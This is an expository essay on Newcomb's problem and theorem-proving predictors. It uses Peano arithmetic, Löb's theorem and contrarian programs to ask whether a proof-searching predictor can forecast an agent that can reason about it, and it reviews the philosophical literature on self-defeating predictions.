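# Theorem-Proving Predictors and Self-Reference in Newcomb's Problem

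## What is the problem, and what is a theorem-proving predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all these rules.

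The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party and published the first analysis in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice ever since.

A theorem-proving predictor is a computer program that forecasts the action of an agent, also a program, by searching for a mathematical proof of what the agent will do. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead has mysterious powers. Whether a theorem-proving predictor can succeed is a question of mathematical logic, where many such questions have definite answers. The agent can also reason about the predictor's proof search.

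### The two arguments

Four outcomes are conceivable:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the rows within each column. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

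The expected-payoff argument for one-boxing weights each outcome by its probability given the choice. Let p be the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 90 per cent and calculate expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At 99 per cent, the figure in Slate, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff until accuracy falls to barely above one half.

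Schmidtz and Wright trace the clash to two ways of dividing the possible states of the world. The table above divides them by what the predictor forecast, but one can also divide them by whether the forecast is right. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither choice now pays more in both cases, so the agent has to consider how likely each case is. Both divisions describe the payoffs correctly, so the payoffs alone cannot settle which choice is better.

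Nozick thought the right choice depended on whether choosing influences the contents of the box or merely gives evidence about them. His response to readers' letters about the problem appeared in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Many of those readers took the dominance argument to be an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this was too simple, because people who accept the argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

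### What Nozick assumed about accuracy

Nozick described the predictor as a being in whom the chooser has "enormous confidence", with a record of correct forecasts about this chooser and many others. He said its forecast will "almost certainly" be right but gave no numerical accuracy. The 90 per cent figure comes from Schmidtz and Wright, who wanted a number to calculate with. Nozick also left the method of prediction open. The being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains, or it might be God. To rule out randomizing as a way around the prediction, he stipulated that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the chooser will let a random event decide.

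Even a stated accuracy figure can mislead, as Schmidtz and Wright note, crediting the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose a predictor forecasts two-boxing for 990 people out of 1,000 and one-boxing for the other 10, and 90 per cent of each kind of forecast are correct. Then 99 people one-box contrary to their forecast and 9 one-box as forecast, so only 9 of the 108 one-boxers find the million. Although the forecasts are 90 per cent accurate, a one-boxer's chance of a full box is one in twelve. The expected-payoff argument instead requires the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes.

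With a perfect predictor, the two probabilities coincide and only two outcomes are possible: $1,000,000 for one-boxers and $1,000 for two-boxers. Some theorists think this makes one-boxing plainly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* disagrees, following Howard Sobel, because an agent who one-boxes and collects the million would still have done better by taking both boxes, so dominance still applies. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, goes further and argues that it is irrational to let infallibility make a difference, and that the temptation to do so is a known kind of cognitive illusion. Newcomb's problem does not require a perfect predictor, but a predictor that works by proof seems to be perfect, since a valid proof from true axioms guarantees its conclusion.

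### The problem as two programs

To reason exactly about such a predictor, one needs the problem in a form that a proof can be about. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supplies one. Its author, who writes as cousin_it, credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a proposal on which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.) The agent is a function A() that takes no input and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. The world is a function U() that returns the agent's winnings. With the variables renamed, the world program looks like this:

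```
def U():
    visible = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the choice
        return opaque
    return visible + opaque
```

The program calls A() twice. The first call is the prediction and the second is the agent's choice. If A() returns 1, the opaque box holds the million and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, the opaque box is empty and U() returns 1,000. Both facts follow from the text of U(), regardless of how A() works. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 never arise, because the two calls run the same code with no input and no randomness, and so return the same value.

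This translation fits poorly with the dominance argument. Saying that two-boxing would add $1,000 requires imagining that the second call returns 2 after the first returned 1, and no program A() behaves that way. A two-boxer may fairly reply that the code just assumes the predictor's success, and that Sobel's point about perfect predictors stands. A commenter on the post had a different worry, that in Newcomb's story the two calls go to separate routines, the agent's own thinking and the predictor's copy of it, and the agent's reasoning fails if the agent cannot verify that the two are the same. In reply to a related question, cousin_it said that the agent doesn't need to be given a tidy version of the world's code, as long as it can prove the untidy version equivalent to the tidy one.

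To use a different kind of predictor, we can replace the first call to A() in the code with a call to a separate program P(). The line then becomes "put in 1,000,000 if P() returns 1". P() may predict the agent's choice by running the agent or by proving something about its source code.

### What a formal system can prove about programs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), where s(y) is the number after y. If 1 abbreviates s(0) and 2 abbreviates s(s(0)), the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes two steps. The second axiom turns s(0) + s(0) into s(s(0) + 0), and the first turns that into s(s(0)). A program can therefore also do proof search, which means going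 through all possible texts in order of length and keeping the proofs.

PA has axioms about numbers but none about programs. Kurt Gödel showed how to code symbols, statements and proofs as numbers. The philosopher Graham Priest (Inference, 2021) compares this to the way a computer stores a program as a string of 0s and 1s. Under such a code, a claim about a program or a proof becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. Let Prov(X) stand for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a PA proof of X.

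PA proves every true statement of the form "this program halts with output a". A completed run of a program is a finite list of machine states, each of which follows from the previous one by a mechanical rule. The list has a code number, and PA can verify that this particular number codes a run of the program ending in a. Programs that run forever have no completed run to check, and PA can prove that they never halt in some cases but not all.

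A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose a program's only instruction is to return 1, and we add to PA the axiom that it returns 2. PA already proves that the program returns 1, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. Soundness is stronger than consistency, but showing the difference requires a result of Gödel's.

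Gödel's second theorem states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, and the same holds for any stronger system whose axioms a program can list. Let C be a program that searches the proofs of PA and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, C runs forever, but PA does not prove this. Adding the axiom "C halts" to PA then gives an unsound system, because the axiom is false. The system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof that C runs forever, and no such proof exists.

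People who work on these problems have confused consistency with soundness. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a system that proves the agent will not take a certain action, which the agent then takes. The paper first called this system inconsistent, but its author changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The system has proved a falsehood, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent does take the action. When the agent is an ordinary program that halts, PA proves its true output, so consistency is enough to keep any system that contains PA from proving a different one.

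Logicians get their strongest results here from self-reference, which Inference describes as using a procedure as its own input. A program can refer to its own code without infinite regress by storing a copy of its text with one gap and inserting the stored text into the gap, which yields the complete text. It can then, for example, count the characters and return 1 if the number is even and 2 if it is odd. Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves in a similar way. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel used the property of being unprovable. The resulting sentence G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

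The logician Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite kind of sentence, an H equivalent to Prov(H), is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement X, if PA proves "if Prov(X), then X", then PA proves X. Henkin's sentence meets this condition by construction, so PA proves it. Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves X, then X" for every X, but PA proves this only for those X that it also proves. Taking X to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second theorem. Taking X to be "this agent one-boxes" hints at a problem for an agent that reasons in PA and would like to assume that a predictor working in PA is right about it.

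### Three predictors

The simplest predictor, P(), runs the agent by calling A() and returns the result. Its prediction is correct whenever A() halts, but it takes as long to run as the agent does. If the agent counts to 10^(10^100) before returning 1, the predictor has to run for just as many steps.

A predictor can instead search for proofs about the agent:

```
def P():
    for each proof in PA, in order of length:
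        if it proves "A() returns 1": return 1
        if it proves "A() returns 2": return 2
```

This predictor never runs A(). For the agent that counts to 10^(10^100), PA has a proof of modest length that the counting ends and the agent returns 1. Checking every shorter text before reaching that proof takes an absurd amount of time, but far less than the counting does. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so the search finds an answer for every agent that halts, and the answer is correct if PA is consistent. If the agent never halts, a sound system contains no proof that it returns anything, so the predictor never halts either.

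A predictor has to fill the boxes eventually, so the obvious solution is to limit its search to proofs up to some maximum length. But the predictor then needs a rule for what to do when it finds no proof, and the maximum is arbitrary. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* likewise criticizes the limit in an earlier model, where the agent did the searching, as a "magic constant" that could not be derived from the world program.

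The post avoids limits by supposing a halting oracle, an imagined device that reports at once whether any given program halts. It can also serve as a provability oracle, since we can learn whether PA proves X by asking it about a program that searches for a proof of X and halts on finding one. In the post, the world still fills the box by calling A(), and the agent consults the oracle, but a predictor could use it too. The predictor would check whether PA proves "A() returns 1", put in the million if it does, and leave the box empty if it doesn't. Proof search alone can't give a negative answer, because finding no proof so far doesn't show that none exists. Leaving the box empty when there is no proof also resembles Nozick's treatment of people who choose at random, who get an empty box for being unpredictable.

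No program can always tell, as the oracle can, whether PA proves a given statement. If PA is sound, the programs it proves to halt are exactly those that do halt. A program that could always tell what PA proves could therefore tell which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. So results about oracle predictors describe an idealised case and carry over to real machines only with some care.

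### Where the circle arises

A proof-searching predictor tries to prove statements that contain the agent's code. If that code just returns 1, it doesn't refer back to the predictor, and no difficulty arises. But in Newcomb's problem the agent knows the set-up. In Nozick's version, the chooser knows the rules, the being knows that the chooser knows them, and so on. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent program the equivalent, the source code of both A() and U(). Once the agent has the predictor's code, it can call P() or search for proofs about P(). P() is then searching for proofs about a program that contains P().

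If an agent A() only returns whatever the predictor P() returns, a predictor that runs the agent never finishes, because P() calls A(), which calls P() again, and so on. A predictor that searches for proofs avoids this loop because it only examines proofs about the agent's finite text. Whether its search succeeds depends on whether PA proves a statement that, like Henkin's sentence, concerns its own provability, in this case through the predictor's code.

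This circle raises two questions. The first is whether the predictor can be perfect. Nozick reported in Gardner that, of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four maintained that the predictor cannot exist because supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. An agent that can call P() and return the opposite lends some support to those four. Nozick also observed that even a fully determined choice could be unpredictable, because the laws governing it might not be recursive, meaning that no program could compute what follows from them.

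Does the circle cause the paradox? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is the correlation between an inferior act and a good state that the act does not bring about. That description mentions neither proof nor self-reference. Suppose we cut every link from the agent's code back to the predictor. One-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree if the encyclopedia is right, but should have nothing left to disagree about if the circle causes the paradox.

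## Can a theorem prover correctly predict every agent?

A theorem prover can correctly predict every agent that halts, but only if it may search forever on some agents that don't halt. A predictor that always returns a forecast is wrong about at least one agent. Both results have short proofs. The agents here are deterministic programs that take no input. The predictor P(x) takes the text x of any agent and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing.

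### An unbounded search is right about every agent that halts

Let P(x) be the proof search without a limit. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof in PA that the agent with text x takes that action.

Suppose the agent halts and returns 1. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so it proves that the agent returns 1. Because PA is sound, it does not also prove that the agent returns 2. P's search therefore finds a proof that the agent returns 1, and P halts and returns 1. The same argument works for an agent that returns 2, and for any sound system that contains PA.

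The argument applies to any agent that halts, even one that searches for proofs itself or calls P on its own text. A run that halts is a finite list of states, which PA can verify. But an agent that calls P may never halt, because the call may never return.

### Every predictor that always halts has a contrarian

Now let P be any program that always halts and returns 1 or 2, whether it uses proofs or not. We can write a contrarian agent for it:

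```
def D():
    d = the full text of D
    if P(d) == 1: return 2
    return 1
```

Like any program, D can obtain its own text. P always halts, so D halts too. If P(d) is 1, D returns 2, and if P(d) is 2, D returns 1. P is therefore wrong about D.

The text of D includes the text of P, so each predictor has a different contrarian. No single agent defeats every predictor. A second predictor can forecast D correctly by running it, and an unbounded search can do so by finding a proof. If the second predictor always halts, it has a contrarian of its own.

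The two results are compatible because the unbounded search doesn't always halt. If a program could check whether any given agent halts, a predictor could return 2 for the agents that never halt and run the search on the rest. This predictor would always halt and would be right about every agent that halts, so it would have no contrarian, which is impossible. So no program can make this check, which is Turing's theorem again. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, starts from Turing's theorem instead. He treats the halting problem as a contest between an agent and a "Universal Predictor", which the agent wins by simulating the predictor and acting against its verdict.

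### The contrarian against four predictors

Let P be the unbounded search, and let D be the contrarian that calls it. If the search found a proof that D returns 1, P(d) would return 1 and D would return 2. If it found a proof that D returns 2, D would return 1. In both cases PA would have proved a falsehood, so if PA is sound, neither proof exists. The search then runs forever, and so does D, which needs its result, so the predictor never fills the opaque box and the agent never chooses.

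P hasn't made a mistake here, and D is no exception to the result about unbounded search, since D doesn't halt. What D's code does is make a prediction unavailable. A proof in a sound system guarantees that the agent will take a certain action. D's code guarantees that, if P finds such a proof first, D will take the other action. Both guarantees can hold only if P never finds a proof. Vladimir_Nesov likewise says that a predictor's forecasts may be correct by construction, in which case they don't become wrong but "cease to be possible". (He also uses the trick inside an agent's own decision procedure, as a "diagonal step" that keeps the agent from proving what it will do.)

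Having P look for a proof that the agent never halts, and return 2 if it finds one, doesn't solve the problem. D calls P, so changing P also changes D. If PA proved that the new D never halts, P would return 2 and D would return 1, so D would halt. PA can't even prove that the original D never halts. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "D returns 1", so the search would end if PA were inconsistent. A PA proof that the search never ends would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. People who trust PA can conclude that D runs forever, but they are assuming something that PA can't prove.

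A predictor with a deadline has to limit its search. Suppose P checks proofs of up to N characters and returns 2 if it finds nothing. This P always halts, so its contrarian D halts too. A proof of either action within the limit would again make PA unsound, so P finds nothing and returns 2. D then returns 1. P's prediction is wrong even though PA has proved nothing false, because the prediction came from P's default rule and not from a proof.

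Since this D halts, PA can prove that it returns 1. One such proof verifies D's whole run, including P's failed search, but every such proof is longer than N characters. With a higher limit, P could find a proof about the old D, but raising the limit also creates a new D, whose action again has no proof within the limit. D gets nothing, because it takes only the opaque box, which is empty. If P's default were 1 instead, D would take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

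With a provability oracle, P needs no limit. It returns 1 if PA proves that the agent returns 1, and 2 otherwise. P always gives an answer, and the answer is right for every ordinary program that halts. An ordinary program can't be P's contrarian because it can't run P.

But suppose the agent shares the oracle, so that D can call P. If PA proved that D returns 1, P(d) would return 1 and D would return 2. If PA is sound, it therefore has no such proof, so P returns 2 and D returns 1. The forecast is wrong again, but this time PA has no proof of D's action at any length. PA proves that "D returns 1" is equivalent to "PA does not prove that D returns 1", so "D returns 1" is a version of Gödel's sentence G. D can halt without PA proving its output because its run depends on a "no" from the oracle, which PA can't verify by checking a finite list of machine states.

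In the last case, the predictor P is an unbounded search and the agent has a time limit. The agent runs P on its own text for M steps. If P returns a result in that time, the agent does the opposite, and otherwise it takes both boxes. P can't finish within M steps, because the agent would then contradict a valid proof. So the agent takes both boxes, and since it always halts, P eventually finds a proof that it does so. This prediction is correct, but it takes more than M steps. To fill the boxes before the agent chooses, the predictor must start early or run on a faster machine.

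### Scriven's argument and the hidden premise

Philosophers discussed predictions that defeat themselves well before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper. One is that a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and another is that it cannot hold enough information about itself. The third, based on Gödel's work, is that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could refuse mathematical questions by printing an error message, a response that would be easy to predict.

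The reply seems fair for a machine that forecasts physical events. But for a theorem-proving predictor, what the agent will do is a mathematical question, and printing an error message doesn't determine what goes in the box.

Donald MacKay, writing from 1960 onwards, was more interested in whether people could believe predictions of their own choices. He held that a prediction counts as true only if it stays true whether or not the person learns of it and believes it. Since predictions of free choices fail this test, he concluded that the choices are "logically indeterminate" until the person makes them. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible, because telling someone a prediction is itself an event that can affect what happens afterwards.

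The contrarian itself comes from Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can defeat it, but an announcement is easy to avoid by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven's point was that secrecy doesn't help if the person can work out the prediction independently. His proof has three conditions:

- The chooser picks rationally between at least two actions and is able to take any of them.
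- The chooser wants to falsify any prediction the predictor makes.
- The chooser knows all the information the predictor uses, and can calculate what follows from it before having to choose.

If the predictor's information implied that the chooser would take a certain action, the chooser would work this out and do something else. Scriven concludes that the information either is false or implies no prediction.

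Scriven anticipated the objection that the proof begs the question by assuming that people can always defy a prediction. According to this objection, if we knew everything about a person, the person would have to do what we predicted. Scriven proposed a test in which a predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he then turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the guess an all-knowing predictor would have made. If Scriven defies every guess in a long series, it is very likely that at least one of them matched. He also thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way, which is much easier to accept than his claims about people.

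Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem. Each time the predictor learns more about the chooser, it can make new predictions, but there are also new choices it cannot predict. However, a chooser with n possible actions can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. Newcomb's problem has only two actions, so if two predictors disagree about an agent, one of them is right.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. How much calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider (their word for the chooser) will do, and vice versa. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts would let both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they think it should be rejected because it leads to Scriven's conclusion.

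Without this premise, whichever side can finish its calculation wins. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never finds out the prediction and so can't defy it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to overlook because of an ambiguity. Against any given avoider, a predictor could finish if it could do enough calculation, and the same is true of an avoider against any given predictor. It doesn't follow that both can finish against each other.

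They also answer the common suggestion that the predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. The avoider duplicates the final prediction, no matter how many reversals came before it.

Lewis and Richardson's analysis fits theorem-proving predictors closely. With a limit of N characters, the predictor doesn't finish in their sense, because its default answer is a guess, and the contrarian duplicates the guess and does the opposite. When the agent can follow the search for only M steps, the predictor finishes and the agent doesn't. Lewis and Richardson also consider a predictor and an avoider with no limits. They conclude that neither would ever stop, as happens when the contrarian meets the unbounded search, but they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

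For a predictor that forecasts only what it can prove in a sound system, we can go further than Lewis and Richardson and show that the Compatibility Premise is false. If the predictor and the agent both finished, the predictor would have proved what the agent does, and the agent would have found the same result and done something else. The system would then have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider that defeats it, and deny only that one avoider could defeat every predictor.

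### When the agent sees the prediction

Rummens and Cuypers think this emphasis on speed is mistaken. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time before the choice, and the agent sees the slip. Let P be the number on the slip and A the agent's action. The agent always does the opposite of the prediction, so A = not-P. A correct prediction requires P = A, and therefore P = not-P, which is impossible. Calculating faster doesn't help the predictor, because the agent only has to read the slip.

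More knowledge doesn't help either. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then everyone who knows this, including the predictor, can tell that the agent will choose 1. But the predictor can't use this knowledge, because if it wrote 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism allows perfect prediction only from outside the universe. The laws and the initial conditions already fix the prediction P and the action A. An outside observer can make a separate prediction, P*, and set it equal to A. A predictor inside the universe has to satisfy P = A, which adds a third equation without adding an unknown. The three equations may still have a solution. For instance, if the agent always follows the prediction written on the slip, every prediction is correct.

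They accuse Scriven of confusing what the information implies with what the predictor can deduce and write down. They think the information does imply what the agent will do, and only the predictor inside the universe can't give the right answer. This is correct for the bounded search. PA proves that D returns 1, and a bystander with a higher limit could find the proof, but P can't return 1 without making D return 2. When the agent shares an oracle, Scriven's claim that the information implies no prediction holds for PA, which doesn't prove what D will do. But PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent does prove that D returns 1.

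According to Rummens and Cuypers, it makes no real difference whether the agent reads the prediction or works it out, because its action depends on P either way. I don't think this holds for Newcomb's problem.

Because the box is opaque, the agent cannot see the prediction and must calculate it before its deadline, so speed matters again. The agent could learn the prediction without calculating it only if the box were transparent.

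Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a simpler contrarian, a box that has a red light and a green light and flashes whichever colour the prediction didn't name. Such a box is clearly possible in a deterministic world, so Ismael asks why a perfect predictor isn't. She answers that past events determine the future only if they are all the events there are, and that nobody inside the world can ever establish this. Something the predictor hasn't detected could always interfere.

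This answer doesn't carry over to programs. The text of D, which includes the text of P, contains everything that bears on what D does, and P still can't give a correct answer even though it has all of this information. Ismael's second point does apply to programs. She notes that every path from the predictor's information to the event goes through the prediction itself, and compares this to asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be wrong. In the box case, the prediction affects the event causally rather than logically, and after a delay.

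Ismael also rejects the physicist Seth Lloyd's attempt to use the halting problem to explain why our decisions are unpredictable. Even a predictor that could solve the halting problem would fail if the agent could use its result, as with the contrarian that shares an oracle.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst points out that there is strictly speaking no paradox, because it is logically impossible for a perfect predictor to reveal its prediction to a working device that defies it. Turing similarly showed that no program can solve the halting problem. Dorst reports that Garrett and Joaquin think this impossibility needs no further explanation. He would still like one, and finds it in the view that laws of nature only summarise everything that happens, including what the device will do later.

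Victor Gijsbers has argued that undecidability underlies every example of the paradox. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that in some clear examples everything remains decidable. The bounded search supports Rummens, because the forecast is wrong even though both programs halt and anyone with enough time can run them to see what they do. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, disputes the larger conclusion that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable. The contrarian programs don't establish this either, since another predictor can often forecast what they do.

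### Wolpert's theorem

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a limit on prediction without referring to agents or programs. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device consists of two functions on U, X and Y. For each history u, X(u) describes how the device is set up, and Y(u) is its final answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

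Let Γ(u) be the quantity we want to predict. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ equal γ?". That is, in every history u where X(u) = x, Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

Wolpert proved that for every device there is a two-valued quantity it can't infer. One such quantity is Γ = −Y, the opposite of the device's answer Y. Suppose the device is asked whether Γ equals 1. The correct answer is yes exactly when the device answers no, so either answer is wrong. The device gives one of these answers in every history, so no setup can guarantee a correct one.

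The theorem assumes only that the quantity has at least two possible values, that the device answers yes or no, and that success means a guaranteed correct answer. It doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. It applies even to oracles, devices that answer after the event, and devices whose setup already includes the correct answer. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". He describes the results as extensions of Epimenides' paradox, a version of the liar paradox, but says the devices cannot refer to themselves.

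Wolpert says that, in a limited sense, his theorem proves Laplace wrong about perfect prediction. As with contrarian agents, each device has a question it can't answer, but he also shows that some other device can answer it. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a person's choice between two boxes will be one of the questions a particular predictor can't answer, so a predictor that must fail at some task might still be right about everyone who faces the boxes. Wolpert and Benford say in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that this result doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem.

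### Does wanting money make an agent a contrarian?

A contrarian defies whatever the predictor forecasts. An agent that only wants money wouldn't defy every forecast, even if it learned the forecast before choosing. Once it knows the forecast, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both boxes. This defies a forecast of one-boxing, but a predictor that forecasts two-boxing will be right even if it announces the forecast.

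To become a contrarian, the agent must also value proving the predictor wrong. Suppose this is worth v dollars to it. If the forecast is two-boxing, defying it is worth v and fulfilling it is worth $1,000, so any v above 1,000 is enough. Scriven's own formula is stricter: the worst outcome of defying a prediction must be better than the best outcome of fulfilling one, so v must be above 1,000,000. But an agent that already knows the forecast only has to compare the two outcomes still open to it.

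*How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox*, an anonymous blog essay, describes a contrarian who faces Newcomb's boxes. He has installed spyware to learn the prediction and plans to do the opposite. To make this plausible, the essay says he hates AI and has no interest in the money.

An agent that wants money may have a reason to avoid being predicted, depending on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. If a predictor with a bounded search fills the box by default, an agent can collect $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and making any proof of this too long for the predictor to find. If the predictor leaves the box empty by default, the same agent gets only $1,000. An agent whose code just returns 1 (take one box) has a very short proof of what it will do, and gets $1,000,000.

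## How can an agent reason about its own predictor?

An agent that bases its choice on what the predictor does must first work out what the predictor does. If the predictor works by running the agent, the agent can't find out by running the predictor, because neither program would halt. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the same regress in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, between two programs that each simulate the other before deciding whether to cooperate.

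The agent and the predictor can search for proofs about each other without causing the regress. But either search might find nothing, because what each program does depends on what PA can prove about the other.

### Two proof searches in a circle

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent one-boxes if PA proves that the box is full, and takes both boxes otherwise. Both have a provability oracle, so they can always determine whether the relevant proof exists.

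Two outcomes seem to fit these rules. Either PA proves both statements, so the box is full and the agent one-boxes, or PA proves neither, so the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes. Löb's theorem shows that the box is full, even though there seems to be nowhere for a proof to start.

Let O be the statement "the agent one-boxes" and F the statement "the box is full". The derivation has four steps:

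1. PA proves "if Prov(O), then F" and "if Prov(F), then O". Both follow from the text of the two programs.
2. PA proves "if Prov(O and F), then Prov(O) and Prov(F)", because a proof of two statements together gives a proof of each.
3. Combining these, PA proves "if Prov(O and F), then O and F".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "O and F".

The predictor therefore fills the box, and the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The derivation uses only the two rules that connect O and F, without assuming that either is true.

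This argument adapts one that LaVictoire and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In their version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result that LaVictoire and colleagues credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote the LessWrong posts as cousin_it. They also call this version of the game analogous to Newcomb's problem. The predictor above is in effect a FairBot that cooperates by filling the box.

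Earlier researchers had achieved cooperation with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but that method wouldn't work between an agent and a predictor, which are different programs. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some shared system proves, and the shared system is strong enough for the argument. The same result holds without oracles if both programs search all proofs up to some large enough length, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

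According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015), this kind of self-reference is why so many of the institute's papers cite Löb. Löb's theorem illustrates what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

The outcome depends on which statements the two programs try to prove. Suppose the predictor instead fills the box unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. PA can't prove that the box is full, because it would then prove that the agent's two-boxing is unprovable in PA, and hence that PA is consistent. The agent therefore finds no proof that the box is full and takes both boxes. For the same reason, PA can't prove that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor fills the box. The agent gets $1,001,000, and the prediction is wrong.

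An agent that one-boxes only if PA proves that the box is full never leaves with nothing, provided PA is sound. But it also one-boxes when the predictor fills the box for everyone, needlessly giving up $1,000. FairBot has the same weakness, since it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. LaVictoire and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

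Translated to Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes only if PA proves that the box is full, and PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the predictor would leave the box empty for an agent that always takes both boxes. The second proof needs the extra axiom because the predictor leaves the box empty when PA fails to prove something. This agent still gets the million from the original predictor, and it takes both boxes if the predictor fills the box for everyone.

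These agents follow fixed rules about the predictor and never calculate what either choice would pay. A two-boxer might ask why an agent that has just proved that the box is full doesn't also take the $1,000 in the other box. To answer, the agent would have to compare the payoffs of its two actions.

### Choosing by proof

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes an agent that makes this comparison. The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where A() is the agent, U() is the world program and u is a payoff. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

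In the simplest program for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor calls A(), the agent finds short proofs of two statements:

- if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000
- if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000

Both follow from the text of U() alone, so the agent one-boxes.

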